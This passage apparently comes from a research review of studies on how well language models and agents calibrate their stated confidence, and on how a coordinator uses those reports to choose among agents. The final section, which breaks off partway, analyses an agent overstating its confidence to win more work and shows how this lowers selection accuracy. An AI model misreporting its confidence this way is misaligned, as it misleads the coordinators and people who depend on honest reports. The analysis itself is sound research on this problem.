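ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. A quarter of the questions test spatial reasoning, a quarter precise arithmetic and a quarter the recall of particular words in well-known books. The rest ask for facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The models come from before autumn 2026.

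Their main finding is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score with an accuracy of 76.0%. This is a weak example, because both Brier scores round to 0.103 and the gap between them is smaller than their variation from run to run. The Brier score also rewards discrimination, not just calibration. GPT-5 at its standard setting had a lower ECE than both models, at 6.7 points compared with 6.9 for Opus and 8.6 for Gemini.

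The problem with a single reputation score is clearer among models with similar accuracy. The last column of the next table shows accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the Brier score each model would get if the coordinator replaced the model's stated confidence with its flat score.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score, stated confidence | Brier score, flat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
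| GPT-5, standard setting | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate. Sonnet's stated confidence was much more informative than its flat score, but Gemini's was no better than its flat score. Of the 15 models, 12 did better with their stated confidence than with their flat score, even without correction. Five models did worse than the benchmark ffrench-Constant and colleagues use, 0.1875, which is the score of an agent that guesses at random and says 25% each time. But a model's own flat score is the fairer comparison, because outcomes are more uncertain for a model that is right 70% of the time than for one that is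 nearly always wrong.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had by far the worst result. Its stated confidence was either about 25% or between 80 and 100%, and its reliability curve was nearly flat. A coordinator should therefore ignore the model's stated confidence, even though that confidence varies a good deal.

The mix of questions probably makes stated confidence look more useful than it would be on ordinary work. When a model recognizes that it can't know the colour of the kiosk, it can state 25%, which separates those 50 questions from the rest. A coordinator that already sorts its tasks by type could mostly make that separation without asking the model how confident it is.

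### Agents that judge their own work

Many agents browse, run programs and edit files, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two benchmarks of such multi-step tasks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The agents attempted every task five times and rated their confidence after each attempt.

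Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially in Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, on the project's website, summarizes this as "Calibration Improves, but Discrimination Stagnates", which leaves out the progress on τ-bench.

Calibration can improve in this way without the agent learning anything about which attempts will fail. If an agent states 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on half of them, it is 40 points overconfident. If a newer version still states 90% but succeeds on 85% of tasks, it is five points overconfident. This would produce the pattern Rabanser and colleagues found on GAIA, though they don't show that it happened.

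Their measure of calibration is based on ECE, so it cannot show whether an agent is more reliable at one confidence level than at another. The τ-bench results also cover only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. Removing those tasks made the agents look better calibrated. When the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident and correct is counted as overconfident. The same would happen in a coordinator's own records if they marked correct answers as wrong.

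*TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science, shows that a single calibration figure can mean little. A verifier accepted about 2% of the proofs by Claude Opus 4.8, whose calibration error was also about 2 points. It accepted 15.6% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol at its second-highest effort setting, whose error was 4.3 points. Opus could have achieved its low error by stating about 2% confidence every time, without recognizing any of its rare successes. The paper calls for reliability diagrams to settle this.

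Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) do plot such curves in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had three older models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. Another copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
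|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

All the curves lie far below perfect calibration. When Gemini gave estimates close to 100%, only about 20% of the attempts succeeded. Seeing the finished code didn't help any of the models distinguish success from failure. It may have made them slightly worse, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the models too readily raise their estimates when code looks plausible.

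Asking the models to look for bugs before estimating lowered their estimates. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the drop was almost the same for good code (11 points) as for bad code (12 points), so it did little to separate the two. Platt scaling of the original estimates improved calibration far more, cutting ECE from 42 points to 1, but it can't improve discrimination. With an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates are accurate on average yet barely distinguish code that works from code that doesn't. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for bad code and 8 for good code, which suggests better discrimination but could be chance (p = 0.09).

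The timing of the question also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% three quarters of the way through. It went from 31 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident, and its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. A coordinator needs separate calibration curves for estimates made before, during and after a task.

The small open models had preferred their own work, but not every model did. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own code 23 points higher than other models' code, while Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own.

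More recent tests of agents had similar results. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents on long, specialized tasks overestimated their own scores on average, and giving them more information about the task reduced the average error and its spread. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compares three ways of asking agents for their confidence. All three gave calibration curves well below the line for perfect calibration, but the confidences were still useful for ranking.

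Stated confidence is more useful on some tasks than others. On AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps, *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.72 for the stated confidence of four models, well above the figures for programming in the table. An estimate that drew on stored experience from earlier tasks reached 0.86. A record of past work can therefore be used both to correct an agent's confidence and to identify likely failures that the agent misses.

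### Accuracy by confidence band in autumn 2026

Two studies from autumn 2026 give the number of successes in each confidence band, which is what a coordinator would need. Neither is large.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field of mathematics. The model had to give itself at least a 50% chance of settling each one. It then spent about three weeks on them, with web searches, calculations and several copies working in parallel. The researchers excluded 13 problems that someone had already solved or that had faulty wording. Of the other 87, the model solved nine, with computer-checked proofs. Its own probabilities implied that it would solve about 54.

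| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Stated chance after a single correction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) | 9% |
| 60 to 69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) | 10% |
| 70 to 79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) | 12% |
| 80 to 89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) | 14% |
| 90 to 99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 15% |

The model was hugely overconfident in every band, but its ratings still helped rank the problems (AUROC 0.714). Someone with time for only a few problems would have done well to start with the ones it rated highest. Multiplying every stated confidence by 0.17 gets the average success rate right but understates how much the rate rises with confidence. It predicts 14% for the 80 to 89% band, where the model solved three of eight problems (38%). This is limited evidence for a curve because, with so few cases, the true rate in that band could be anywhere from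 about 14 to 69%. The model's nine solutions are also not all independent, since at least five came from just two lines of argument.

How the model chose its problems probably made it look worse. If its estimates contain random errors, choosing problems with high estimates tends to select those it overestimated. A coordinator that always uses the most confident agent favours overestimates in the same way. The study covers predictions made before the model starts work, which can help a coordinator assign a problem but not choose between finished answers.

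Sánchez's test with financial documents does cover finished answers. It has 41 questions, and each agent answered each of them three times. In one condition the agent had only the relevant documents, and in the other it had to find them in a larger collection. These are the results for the two upper bands, which hold almost all the answers:

| Agent | Documents | Confidence band | Answers | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
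|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 80 to 89% | 20 | 86% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 90 to 100% | 97 | 95% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full collection | 80 to 89% | 26 | 85% | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full collection | 90 to 100% | 81 | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 90 to 100% | 123 | 99% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full collection | 80 to 89% | 3 | 86% | 33% |
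| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full collection | 90 to 100% | 118 | 98% | 81% |

Claude Fable 5 was about as accurate as it claimed when it was most confident, but some 20 points overconfident when it stated between 80 and 89%, which is the reverse of the pattern people usually fear. When it had only the relevant documents, its confidence averaged 92% and its accuracy was 89%, so dividing accuracy by confidence gives a correction factor of 0.97. Applying that factor to the answers in the 80–89% range would lower their average stated confidence from 86% to 84%, and the coordinator would still overrate them by 19 points.

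For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, a single score of 83% fully describes the first condition, because all its answers are in one confidence band. Choosing the agent with the higher stated confidence would select GPT almost every time, although Claude was right more often. The two curves suggest it would be better to use Claude when it states at least 90% confidence and GPT otherwise. However, the questions on which Claude was less confident may have been hard for GPT too, and Sánchez found that the agents tended to get the same questions wrong. GPT's 83% is an average over all questions, so its accuracy may be lower on the ones this rule would give it.

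Chance and grading errors could also explain part of the dip in Claude's curve. Even if all 20 answers in the first row were independent, their accuracy would have a standard error of about 11 points, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent. The same 41 questions appear in both conditions, so the second result of 65% is only weak confirmation. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their form, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". When Sánchez allowed for a few such variants, 46 answers across all six agents changed from wrong to right. If a handful of those were in the small band where the dip appears, correcting them would remove much of it.

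### Forecasts of future events

Forecasting has an advantage for this kind of test because the answers can't be in a model's training data. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) had seven model versions predict football matches. Each gave probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, and separately stated its confidence in the forecast as a whole.

The average of the seven models' probabilities was fairly well calibrated, with deviations in some ranges but no consistent over- or underconfidence. However, averaging can hide individual models' errors. If one model gives 80% and another gives 60% when both should give 70%, their average looks perfect. The averaged curve is therefore useful to someone who wants to pool the forecasts, but it gives a coordinator almost no basis for deciding which of the seven models to believe.

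The separate confidence ratings address that question more directly. The study ranked them within each model so that a model that usually gives high ratings would not dominate the top group. From the least to the most confident group, the share of matches where the outcome the model rated likeliest came true rose from 49.8% to 73.1%. Part of this steep rise may come from the matches themselves, since every model can be confident and right when a strong team plays a weak one. If all seven are sure about the same matches, their confidence shows which forecasts to rely on but gives no reason to prefer one model's forecast to another's.

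## Experiments on choosing among several agents

Tests of single models show that accuracy can vary with stated confidence and that the pattern differs from model to model. They don't show that a coordinator who knows this will choose better answers. Testing that requires giving several agents the same tasks and comparing ways of choosing among them. The paper on MARGIN, the method that keeps a separate correction for each of three confidence bands, reports a large experiment of this kind. Armstrong, who works at the telecoms company Ericsson, has revised the paper several times. The results below come from the version of October 8, 2026, unless the text mentions an earlier one.

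### How MARGIN corrects confidence and chooses an answer

MARGIN divides the confidence scale into three equal bands. For each model and band it keeps two running averages, one of how often the model was right and one of the confidence it stated. When it learns whether an answer was right, it updates both:

new average = 0.96 × old average + 0.04 × latest value.

Older answers therefore fade. After 25 more answers in the same band, an answer has about a third of its original weight. The band's ratio is its average accuracy divided by its average confidence. Because a band with few answers gives an unreliable ratio, MARGIN shrinks it toward the model's overall ratio. With n answers in the band,

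correction = (n × band ratio + 100 × overall ratio) / (n + 100).

Suppose a model has given 60 answers in its top confidence band, with running averages of 70% for accuracy and 90% for confidence, a ratio of 0.78. Across all bands, the averages are 68% and 80%, a ratio of 0.85, so the correction is 0.82. If the model now states 95% confidence, MARGIN lowers it to 78%.

The answer is wrong. The band's average accuracy falls to 67.2%, its average confidence rises to 90.2%, and its ratio of accuracy to confidence drops to 0.745. If the overall averages move in the same way, the model's next stated confidence of 95% is adjusted to 75%, compared with 79% if the answer had been right.

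MARGIN then takes a weighted vote by adding up the corrected confidences for each answer and picking the answer with the highest total. The model at 78% can still lose if two other models agree on a different answer with corrected confidences of 45% and 40%.

Because of the fading, each running average is, in the long run, as noisy as a plain average of 49 answers, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 6 points however long the model has been in use. The shrinkage formula doesn't account for this, because it counts every answer the band has ever received. After 900 answers, it puts 90% of the weight on the band's own ratio, even though that ratio is hardly more precise than it was after 100.

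Armstrong updates the averages by the same step after right and wrong answers. Some reputation systems instead lower trust faster than they raise it. If a right answer moves the average by a fraction u of the remaining distance and a wrong one by a fraction d, the long-run average for a model with accuracy a is

u × a / (u × a + d × (1 − a)).

With u = 0.02 and d = 0.06, a model that is right 80% of the time ends up with an average of 57%. In an earlier version's test of this kind of rule, with steps of 0.02 and 0.08, ECE rose from 4.5 to 30.3 points when the workload changed only slightly. The case for equal steps assumes that agents don't adjust their reports to the score they receive.

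### When the surest models fail most

The experiment used 18 open-weight models from late 2025, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama models. Half ran in the cloud and half on local machines. All are mid-tier, so the effects may differ in size for the strongest current models.

On BigCodeBench, a hard set of programming tasks, the models' average stated confidence correlated at −0.69 with their accuracy, so the most confident models tended to be the least accurate. In figures from an earlier version, Mistral 7B, a small local model, stated 99.4% confidence on average and passed 1.4% of the tasks. A few strong models were underconfident. A version of DeepSeek's R1 stated 51.5% confidence on LiveCodeBench, another programming benchmark, and passed 69.9% of the tasks.

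Armstrong calls this confidence inversion, and it makes choosing by stated confidence worse than tossing a coin. When one model was right and another wrong on the same BigCodeBench task, the right one had the higher confidence only 42.4% of the time. MARGIN's correction raised this rate, called pairwise resolution, to 63.4%.

Inversion across a pool is a difference between agents, though, and doesn't show how any one agent's reliability varies with its confidence. Each model could still be more accurate when it is more confident. One number per agent can correct the inversion. A flat score would rate Mistral 7B at 1.4%, and a single correction factor would lower its usual stated confidence of 99% to about the same figure.

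A flat score could also produce a pairwise resolution like MARGIN's. Suppose two agents are right 30% and 20% of the time, with independent errors. The first alone is right on 24% of tasks, and the second alone on 14%. A coordinator that ignores stated confidence and always prefers the first agent therefore picks the right answer in 63% of the cases where exactly one agent is right.

An earlier version of the paper gives some evidence that much of the gain is of this kind. It reports pairwise resolution for all 18 models and for the nine cloud models alone:

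| Benchmark | All 18 models, stated confidence | All 18, after MARGIN | Nine cloud models, stated confidence | Nine cloud models, after MARGIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 59.0% | 81.5% | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| MBPP | 48.9% | 77.6% | 56.9% | 69.3% |
| BigCodeBench | 43.4% | 70.7% | 51.6% | 58.4% |

HumanEval and MBPP are easier sets of short Python problems. Without the local models, stated confidence was better than chance on all three benchmarks, and MARGIN's gain shrank from 22–29 points to 6–12. So the inversion came largely from mixing weak, very confident local models with stronger ones. A coordinator could get much of the same benefit by excluding the weak models or ranking them low with a flat score. The remaining gain could come from better use of stated confidence, but the nine cloud models also differ in accuracy, so a flat score might account for some of it too.

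Armstrong also tested an alternative to stated confidence on the same nine models, running each model several more times on the same task and measuring how often it gave the same answer. Without correction, this agreement gave a pairwise resolution of 79.0% on MBPP and 69.9% on BigCodeBench, about ten points above corrected stated confidence. On HumanEval it was slightly below, at 74.4%. Applying MARGIN to the agreement signal added only 0.8 points on BigCodeBench, but 9.2 on HumanEval. The drawback is that every extra sample requires running the model again, whereas MARGIN's own arithmetic takes almost no compute.

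### Selection accuracy and the role of ties

On BigCodeBench, selection accuracy rose from 13.9% with stated confidence to 27.9% with MARGIN, but much of the 13.9% figure has little to do with confidence. Models tend to state round numbers near 100%, so different answers often get the same total in the vote. With stated confidence, the top answers tied on 78.5% of tasks, and the program chose the tied answer that came first in the order of the models' names.

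An appendix to the October version checks how much this mattered, by giving each tied answer an equal chance:

| Benchmark | Tasks tied, stated confidence | Tasks tied, MARGIN | Selection accuracy, stated confidence | Selection accuracy, MARGIN | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 62.2% | 16.1% | 86.2% | 95.0% | 8.8 points (6.6 to 11.1) |
| MBPP | 59.9% | 3.2% | 81.6% | 92.2% | 10.6 points (8.4 to 12.9) |
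| BigCodeBench | 78.5% | 1.2% | 15.1% | 27.9% | 12.8 points (8.1 to 17.4) |

Breaking ties with equal odds instead of by name barely changes the BigCodeBench result. On HumanEval, MARGIN's gain was inconclusive when ties were broken by name, but it is clear with equal odds. The order of the names probably happened to favour good models. If so, it acted as a crude flat score on the 62% of tasks with a tie, and it did well enough that MARGIN could not clearly beat it.

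Breaking ties may also explain part of MARGIN's gain on the other benchmarks. Its corrections are fractions that depend on each model's record, so two models that both say 100% almost never end up with the same corrected confidence. Any per-agent number would also break the tie. A coordinator could choose by stated confidence and use the flat score only to settle ties. On BigCodeBench, the flat score would then decide more than three quarters of the choices.

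All of these selection results, including those in the appendix, compare MARGIN only with uncorrected stated confidence, not with a flat score or a single correction factor. They are good evidence that a coordinator shouldn't choose by raw confidence in such a pool, but they don't show which correction it should use.

The May version claimed that MARGIN beat always using the single best model on three of four benchmarks. A coordinator with perfect flat scores would always use that model, so this comparison is closer to the right test. But MARGIN's vote also draws on agreement among many models, while the best model answers alone. A flat score used as the weight in the same vote might also have beaten the best model.

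### What three bands add to one

With a single band, MARGIN becomes a single correction factor with a short memory. Armstrong compared different numbers of bands by letting models build up a record on one benchmark and then switching them to another. One band did as well as three on most of these switches. On one switch, the ECE was 13.05 points with one band and 13.10 with three, while on another, three bands were better by 0.54 points. Ten or twenty bands made the ECE worse on BigCodeBench.

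An earlier version covers more of the range. Its figures for three bands match those for MARGIN without shrinkage, so the table adds results with shrinkage from a separate test. All figures are ECE in points after the change.

| Workload change | One band | Three bands, no shrinkage | Three bands, with shrinkage | Ten bands, no shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval to BigCodeBench | 9.7 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 15.0 |
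| MBPP to CodeContests | 4.1 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| MBPP to MBPP+ | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.1 |

MBPP+ is a version of MBPP with similar difficulty, while CodeContests contains competition problems. When the workload hardly changed, ten bands performed best, though by less than a point. When it changed a lot, extra bands hurt performance unless shrinkage pulled them together, and even with shrinkage, three bands were about as good as one.

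The harm arises because each band's running average has to adjust separately after a model's accuracy changes. Suppose a model's accuracy drops by 70 points and it then gives 100 answers. With one band, the running average is still off by about 1 point after those answers. With three equally used bands, each gets 33 answers and its average is off by 18 points. With ten equally used bands, each gets ten answers and its average is off by 47 points.

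Three bands likely help so little because most reports fall in the top band, though this is an inference that the experiment does not establish. The top band runs from 67 to 100%, and many models of this kind almost always state a confidence in that range. Three bands would then differ from one on only a few answers. If so, the test would provide little evidence about agents that use the whole scale, or about a boundary at 90%, where the difference might matter more.

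One band and three bands have equal ECE. Because ECE doesn't measure discrimination, using three bands could still help somewhat in selecting agents, but the equal figures give no reason to expect that.

### The flat score and the speed of forgetting

The paper also tests "windowed accuracy, replace", a flat score that ignores stated confidence and uses the model's recent accuracy. Its ECE was far higher than MARGIN's after a change of workload, but 8.8 points lower when the methods started on BigCodeBench with no earlier record.

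MARGIN's short memory may explain much of the first result, so that result may be weaker evidence for using stated confidence than it appears. When Armstrong lengthened the memory from the default of about 25 answers to about 200, MARGIN's ECE after the change rose from about 13 points to 47, even though it still used stated confidence and three bands.

A rough calculation gives figures of about this size. An earlier version used 148 problems from BigCodeBench. Over 148 answers, a running average with a memory of 200 retains, on average, about 71% of its initial error, while one with a memory of 25 retains about 17%. If models that seemed to deserve 90% confidence on easy problems are right only 20 or 25% of the time on hard ones, the average error is nearly 50 percentage points with the longer memory and about 12 with the shorter. From this I infer that MARGIN likely beat the flat score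 after the change mainly because it discounted old results faster. A fair test would give the flat score an equally short memory.

MARGIN probably starts poorly because it initially assumes that a model's accuracy in each band equals the band's midpoint, which is 83% for the top band. Most models do far worse than that on BigCodeBench, so MARGIN needs a few dozen answers per model to correct this estimate. Starting from a lower figure might remove much of the gap without changing the bands.

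Another comparison from a cold start had similar results. MARGIN's ECE was 3.2 points higher than that of Platt scaling that updates as results arrive, 6.2 points higher than that of confidence bands that count only recent answers, 7.4 points higher than that of the flat score, and 8.2 points higher than that of "windowed accuracy, multiply", a single correction factor. The comparison with a fifth method, banding with gradual forgetting, was inconclusive. Armstrong presents MARGIN's advantages as corrections that people can inspect, sensible handling of new and returning models, and the ability to cope with a changing pool, and doesn't claim that it has the lowest ECE.

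Updating seems to matter more than the choice of method. In an earlier version, corrections learned on one benchmark and then frozen were always better than raw confidence on the next one, but corrections learned on the new benchmark had an ECE three to four times lower. After a change from HumanEval to BigCodeBench, frozen temperature scaling, Platt scaling and banding all had an ECE of 62 or 63 points, while MARGIN had 11. The frozen methods had also learned from confidence, one of them band by band, but this didn't help once the accuracies they had learned were out of date.

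### When the coordinator checks only the answer it chose

In the experiments so far, every model received a grade on every task. That is realistic for programming tasks with automatic tests, because a coordinator can run the tests on all the answers. It is less realistic when checking takes a person's time, or when the coordinator acts on one answer and sees only that answer's result.

When Armstrong repeated the experiment with feedback only on the chosen answer, MARGIN's ECE rose from 13 points to 46. The other methods that learned from the same information also did much worse, so the problem isn't specific to bands.

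The coordinator has much less to learn from in this setting because it checks only the answers it chooses. If 18 models each answer 148 tasks, it gets 148 grades instead of 2,664, an average of about eight per model. The grades are also unevenly spread. The coordinator chooses a model with a high starting correction, trusts it less after it fails, and then moves on to the next one. A good model that fails early may never recover, because the coordinator stops choosing it and so stops checking it.

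Keeping a separate record for each confidence band makes this worse. A single score per model requires 18 estimates for 18 models, while three bands require 54 from the same 148 grades. Bands that the coordinator seldom trusts would receive almost no grades. To collect more, the coordinator could check some unchosen answers at random. Grading one extra answer per task, picked evenly from the other models, would give each model about eight more grades over 148 tasks, which is still a small number to divide among three bands.

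### How the claims have changed since May

In the May version, MARGIN reportedly raised pairwise resolution to between 70 and 89%. The October figure for BigCodeBench was 63.4%. The corresponding selection result rose only from 27.7% in an earlier version to 27.9%.

The intervals changed more. Earlier versions reported a 5.7-point gain in selection accuracy on HumanEval, with a 95% interval from 5.6 to 5.8. That interval came from presenting the same problems in 100 different orders, so it measured the small effect of order but not how much the result might change with different problems. The October version bases its interval on differences between problems, and with its fixed rule for ties the HumanEval gain is no longer clear. It also notes that rearranging the same observations "adds no new experiments".

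Where confidence is inverted, a correction can lower ECE without raising selection above chance, contrary to the argument in an earlier version. For example, replacing every model's confidence with the average accuracy of the whole pool would bring the pool's ECE to zero, but all the models would then tie and the coordinator would choose at random.

### Better calibration with worse answers

*Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA* (Martinez, 2026) gives a real example of the difference between calibration and selection. Four copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered multiple-choice medical questions in the roles of lung, heart, nerve and digestive specialists. The test used only questions on which the four initially disagreed, so there was always a choice to make.

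Each specialist stated a confidence and then checked its own reasoning. The program extracted four factual claims and had the model answer a question about each one twice, once with the original reasoning in view and once without it. If two of the four pairs of answers disagreed, the program halved the specialist's confidence. It then added up the resulting scores for each option and chose the one with the highest total. This is similar to MARGIN's method, but it uses no record of past results.

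| 250 questions from | Checking | Average confidence | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | No | 90.5% | 33.6 points | 57.2% |
| MedQA | Yes | 56.9% | 9.1 points | 59.2% |
| MedMCQA | No | 90.0% | 43.3 points | 46.8% |
| MedMCQA | Yes | 54.8% | 17.6 points | 44.0% |

On MedMCQA, which relies more on recalling facts, checking cut the ECE by more than half, but accuracy fell by 2.8 points. That left the full system slightly below the 44.7% that the four specialists averaged individually. On MedQA, accuracy rose by two points. Both accuracy changes amount to a few questions out of 250 and could be chance. The fall in ECE is much larger, mostly because the checks lowered average confidence by about 35 points, which brought it close to the true accuracy. That helps people decide whether to trust the final answer, but lowering all four specialists' confidence by a similar amount would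 not help the coordinator choose among them.

### Correcting each agent before and after a debate

Some systems let agents read one another's reasoning and answer again. The coordinator then has more reports to weigh, and they are no longer independent. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) studied the simplest case, with two agents and one exchange. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence before the exchange and again afterwards, which makes four reports.

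They first fit a reliability curve for each model on a small set of graded questions. The curve has the form

corrected log odds = a × log(p) − b × log(1 − p) + c,

where p is the original confidence. With a equal to b, this is Platt scaling on the log odds. A third parameter lets the curve bend differently at the two ends of the scale. They then tested two ways of combining the corrected reports. Weighted voting learns how much to trust each of the four reports and adds up the weighted log odds behind every answer. The other method, gated fusion, decides for each agent whether its second answer should replace its first, which happens only if its confidence has risen by more than a learned threshold. It then combines the two remaining reports.

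If both agents give the same answer at 80%, and their evidence is independent, the combined probability is

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%.

If two agents give different answers with 80% and 60% confidence, the method chooses the first agent's answer and estimates a 73% chance that it is right, assuming exactly one of the answers is right.

Agents that have read each other's arguments don't have independent evidence, so these figures are too high. Elahi and colleagues corrected them by multiplying the combined log odds by one learned number, which was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings and had a median of 0.65. At the median, the 94% becomes 86% and the 73% becomes 65%. For gated fusion with stated confidence, the correction cut the ECE from 11.2 points to 6.3. It changed none of the final choices, because it scales the evidence for both agents equally. As in the earlier arithmetic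 on correlated errors, dependence between two agents affects how confident the coordinator should be in its choice more than it affects which agent to choose.

The study also includes a baseline close to a flat score. For each pair, this baseline used the first answer from the agent with the better record on the graded questions, and kept to that agent on every question. The next table gives the change from this baseline in percentage points of F1, an accuracy measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. Each figure averages six pairs drawn from 14 open models. Where a method uses a confidence signal, that signal is stated confidence.

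| Method | BoolQ | VAST | EZStance | HatEval | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always debate, use the better agent | −4.8 | −6.0 | −8.2 | −3.3 | +4.4 | −3.6 |
| Debate only after disagreement, use the better agent | −0.2 | −2.2 | −0.6 | +4.8 | +3.1 | +1.0 |
| Weighted voting | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.9 | +2.0 | +3.8 | +1.3 |
| Gated fusion | +0.5 | −0.6 | −0.9 | +3.4 | +3.4 | +1.2 |

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a text. The task in VAST and EZStance is to identify the position a text takes, and in HatEval it is to decide whether a post is hateful. On average, the two methods that use confidence beat the flat score by a little over one point. Debating only after a disagreement, and then using the agent with the better record, beat it by one point without using confidence. The curves and learned weights therefore added only about a quarter of a point to the average,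 well within what chance could produce. Their main benefit for accuracy was avoiding the losses that unrestricted debate caused on four of the five tests.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which answers to withhold. Elahi and colleagues removed the least confident answers step by step and measured the accuracy of those that remained. On this measure, gated fusion beat the single agent and both kinds of debate, with a median gain of 2.2 points over debating only after disagreement. A coordinator that can pass doubtful tasks to a person would therefore gain more from these methods than one that must always choose an answer. The gain also depended on the debate. Combining only the two agents' first answers, the closest match to a coordinator that collects independent replies, was significantly less effective.

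These results don't isolate the effect of reliability curves, because the debate also changes the answers and the comparison includes no version with a single correction factor. Each system was also fitted and tested on the same kind of task, so the results don't show how the curves perform when the workload changes.

### What agreement means after agents have talked

A coordinator that counts agreeing agents has the same problem as one that adds up their confidences. Suppose five agents answer in a chain, and the last four copy the first. Their vote is always unanimous, but it is right only as often as the first agent is. But if five agents work separately on a question with many possible wrong answers, even three matching answers are strong evidence, because agents that make independent mistakes rarely make the same one.

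In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested panels of agents in five arrangements: separate answers, a debate, a chain, a tree, and a hub that passes messages between the others. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, panels whose agents worked separately were right more often than the share of agreeing votes suggested. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, panels that answered in a chain were right less often than their vote share suggested.

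One correction for all vote shares would have to raise the first panel's confidence and lower the second's. Correcting each benchmark separately with Platt scaling cut the average ECE of vote shares from 18.0 points to 8.2. AUROC stayed at 0.73 because two panels with the same vote share still received the same score.

Their method, CAGE-CAL, tries to tell such panels apart. It runs the same agents on the same question twice, once with communication and once without. For each run it records how confident the agents are, which agents agree, and which pairs have tended to succeed or fail together on similar questions. It also records which agents share a model family or prompt type. A trained network then compares the two runs and estimates the chance that the panel's answer is right. If agents agree only after talking, the network can learn to treat their agreement as weaker evidence.

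CAGE-CAL separated right panel answers from wrong ones better than the methods Huang and colleagues compared it with, and its ECE was competitive. They also used its estimates to choose an arrangement of agents for each question, which gave more accurate answers than the best fixed arrangement. This selects by conditional reliability among ways of organizing a panel rather than among agents. Unlike a record of past answers, CAGE-CAL requires the agents to answer each new question both with and without communication.

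Even if a coordinator kept separate reliability curves for the confidence an agent states before and after reading a colleague's answer, the curves would miss some of the information in the colleague's own confidence. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) uses a stricter condition called cross-calibration, which holds when one agent's probabilities remain correct after we split the cases by what the other agent said.

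Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this. In the earlier example of agents A and B, A's 60% answers were right 60% of the time overall, but their accuracy varied with what B stated. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* extends the condition to conversations, where the forecasts in each round must stay correct given those of the round before. An agent that meets this condition has already made full use of the information in its partner's last forecast.

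## What agents do when their stated confidence decides who is chosen

A reliability curve helps a coordinator only while the agent keeps using each confidence level in the same way. The experiments on choosing among agents could assume this because, as Armstrong states, the models in the tests of MARGIN never saw the corrections and their way of reporting stayed fixed. But if stating a higher number wins work, an agent that benefits from work has a reason to state 90% for answers it used to put at 60%, and the old curve would no longer show how reliable its 90% answers are.

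### What an agent gains by overstating

Suppose agent A is right 60% of the time on half of its tasks and 90% of the time on the other half, and can tell which is which. Its only rival is right 80% of the time and always reports 80%. If A reports honestly, the coordinator does best by choosing A when A reports 90% and the rival otherwise, which gets 85% of tasks right. Now suppose A reports whatever brings it the most work.

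If the coordinator goes by raw confidence, A states 90% every time and gets every task. Selection accuracy falls to A's overall accuracy, 75%.

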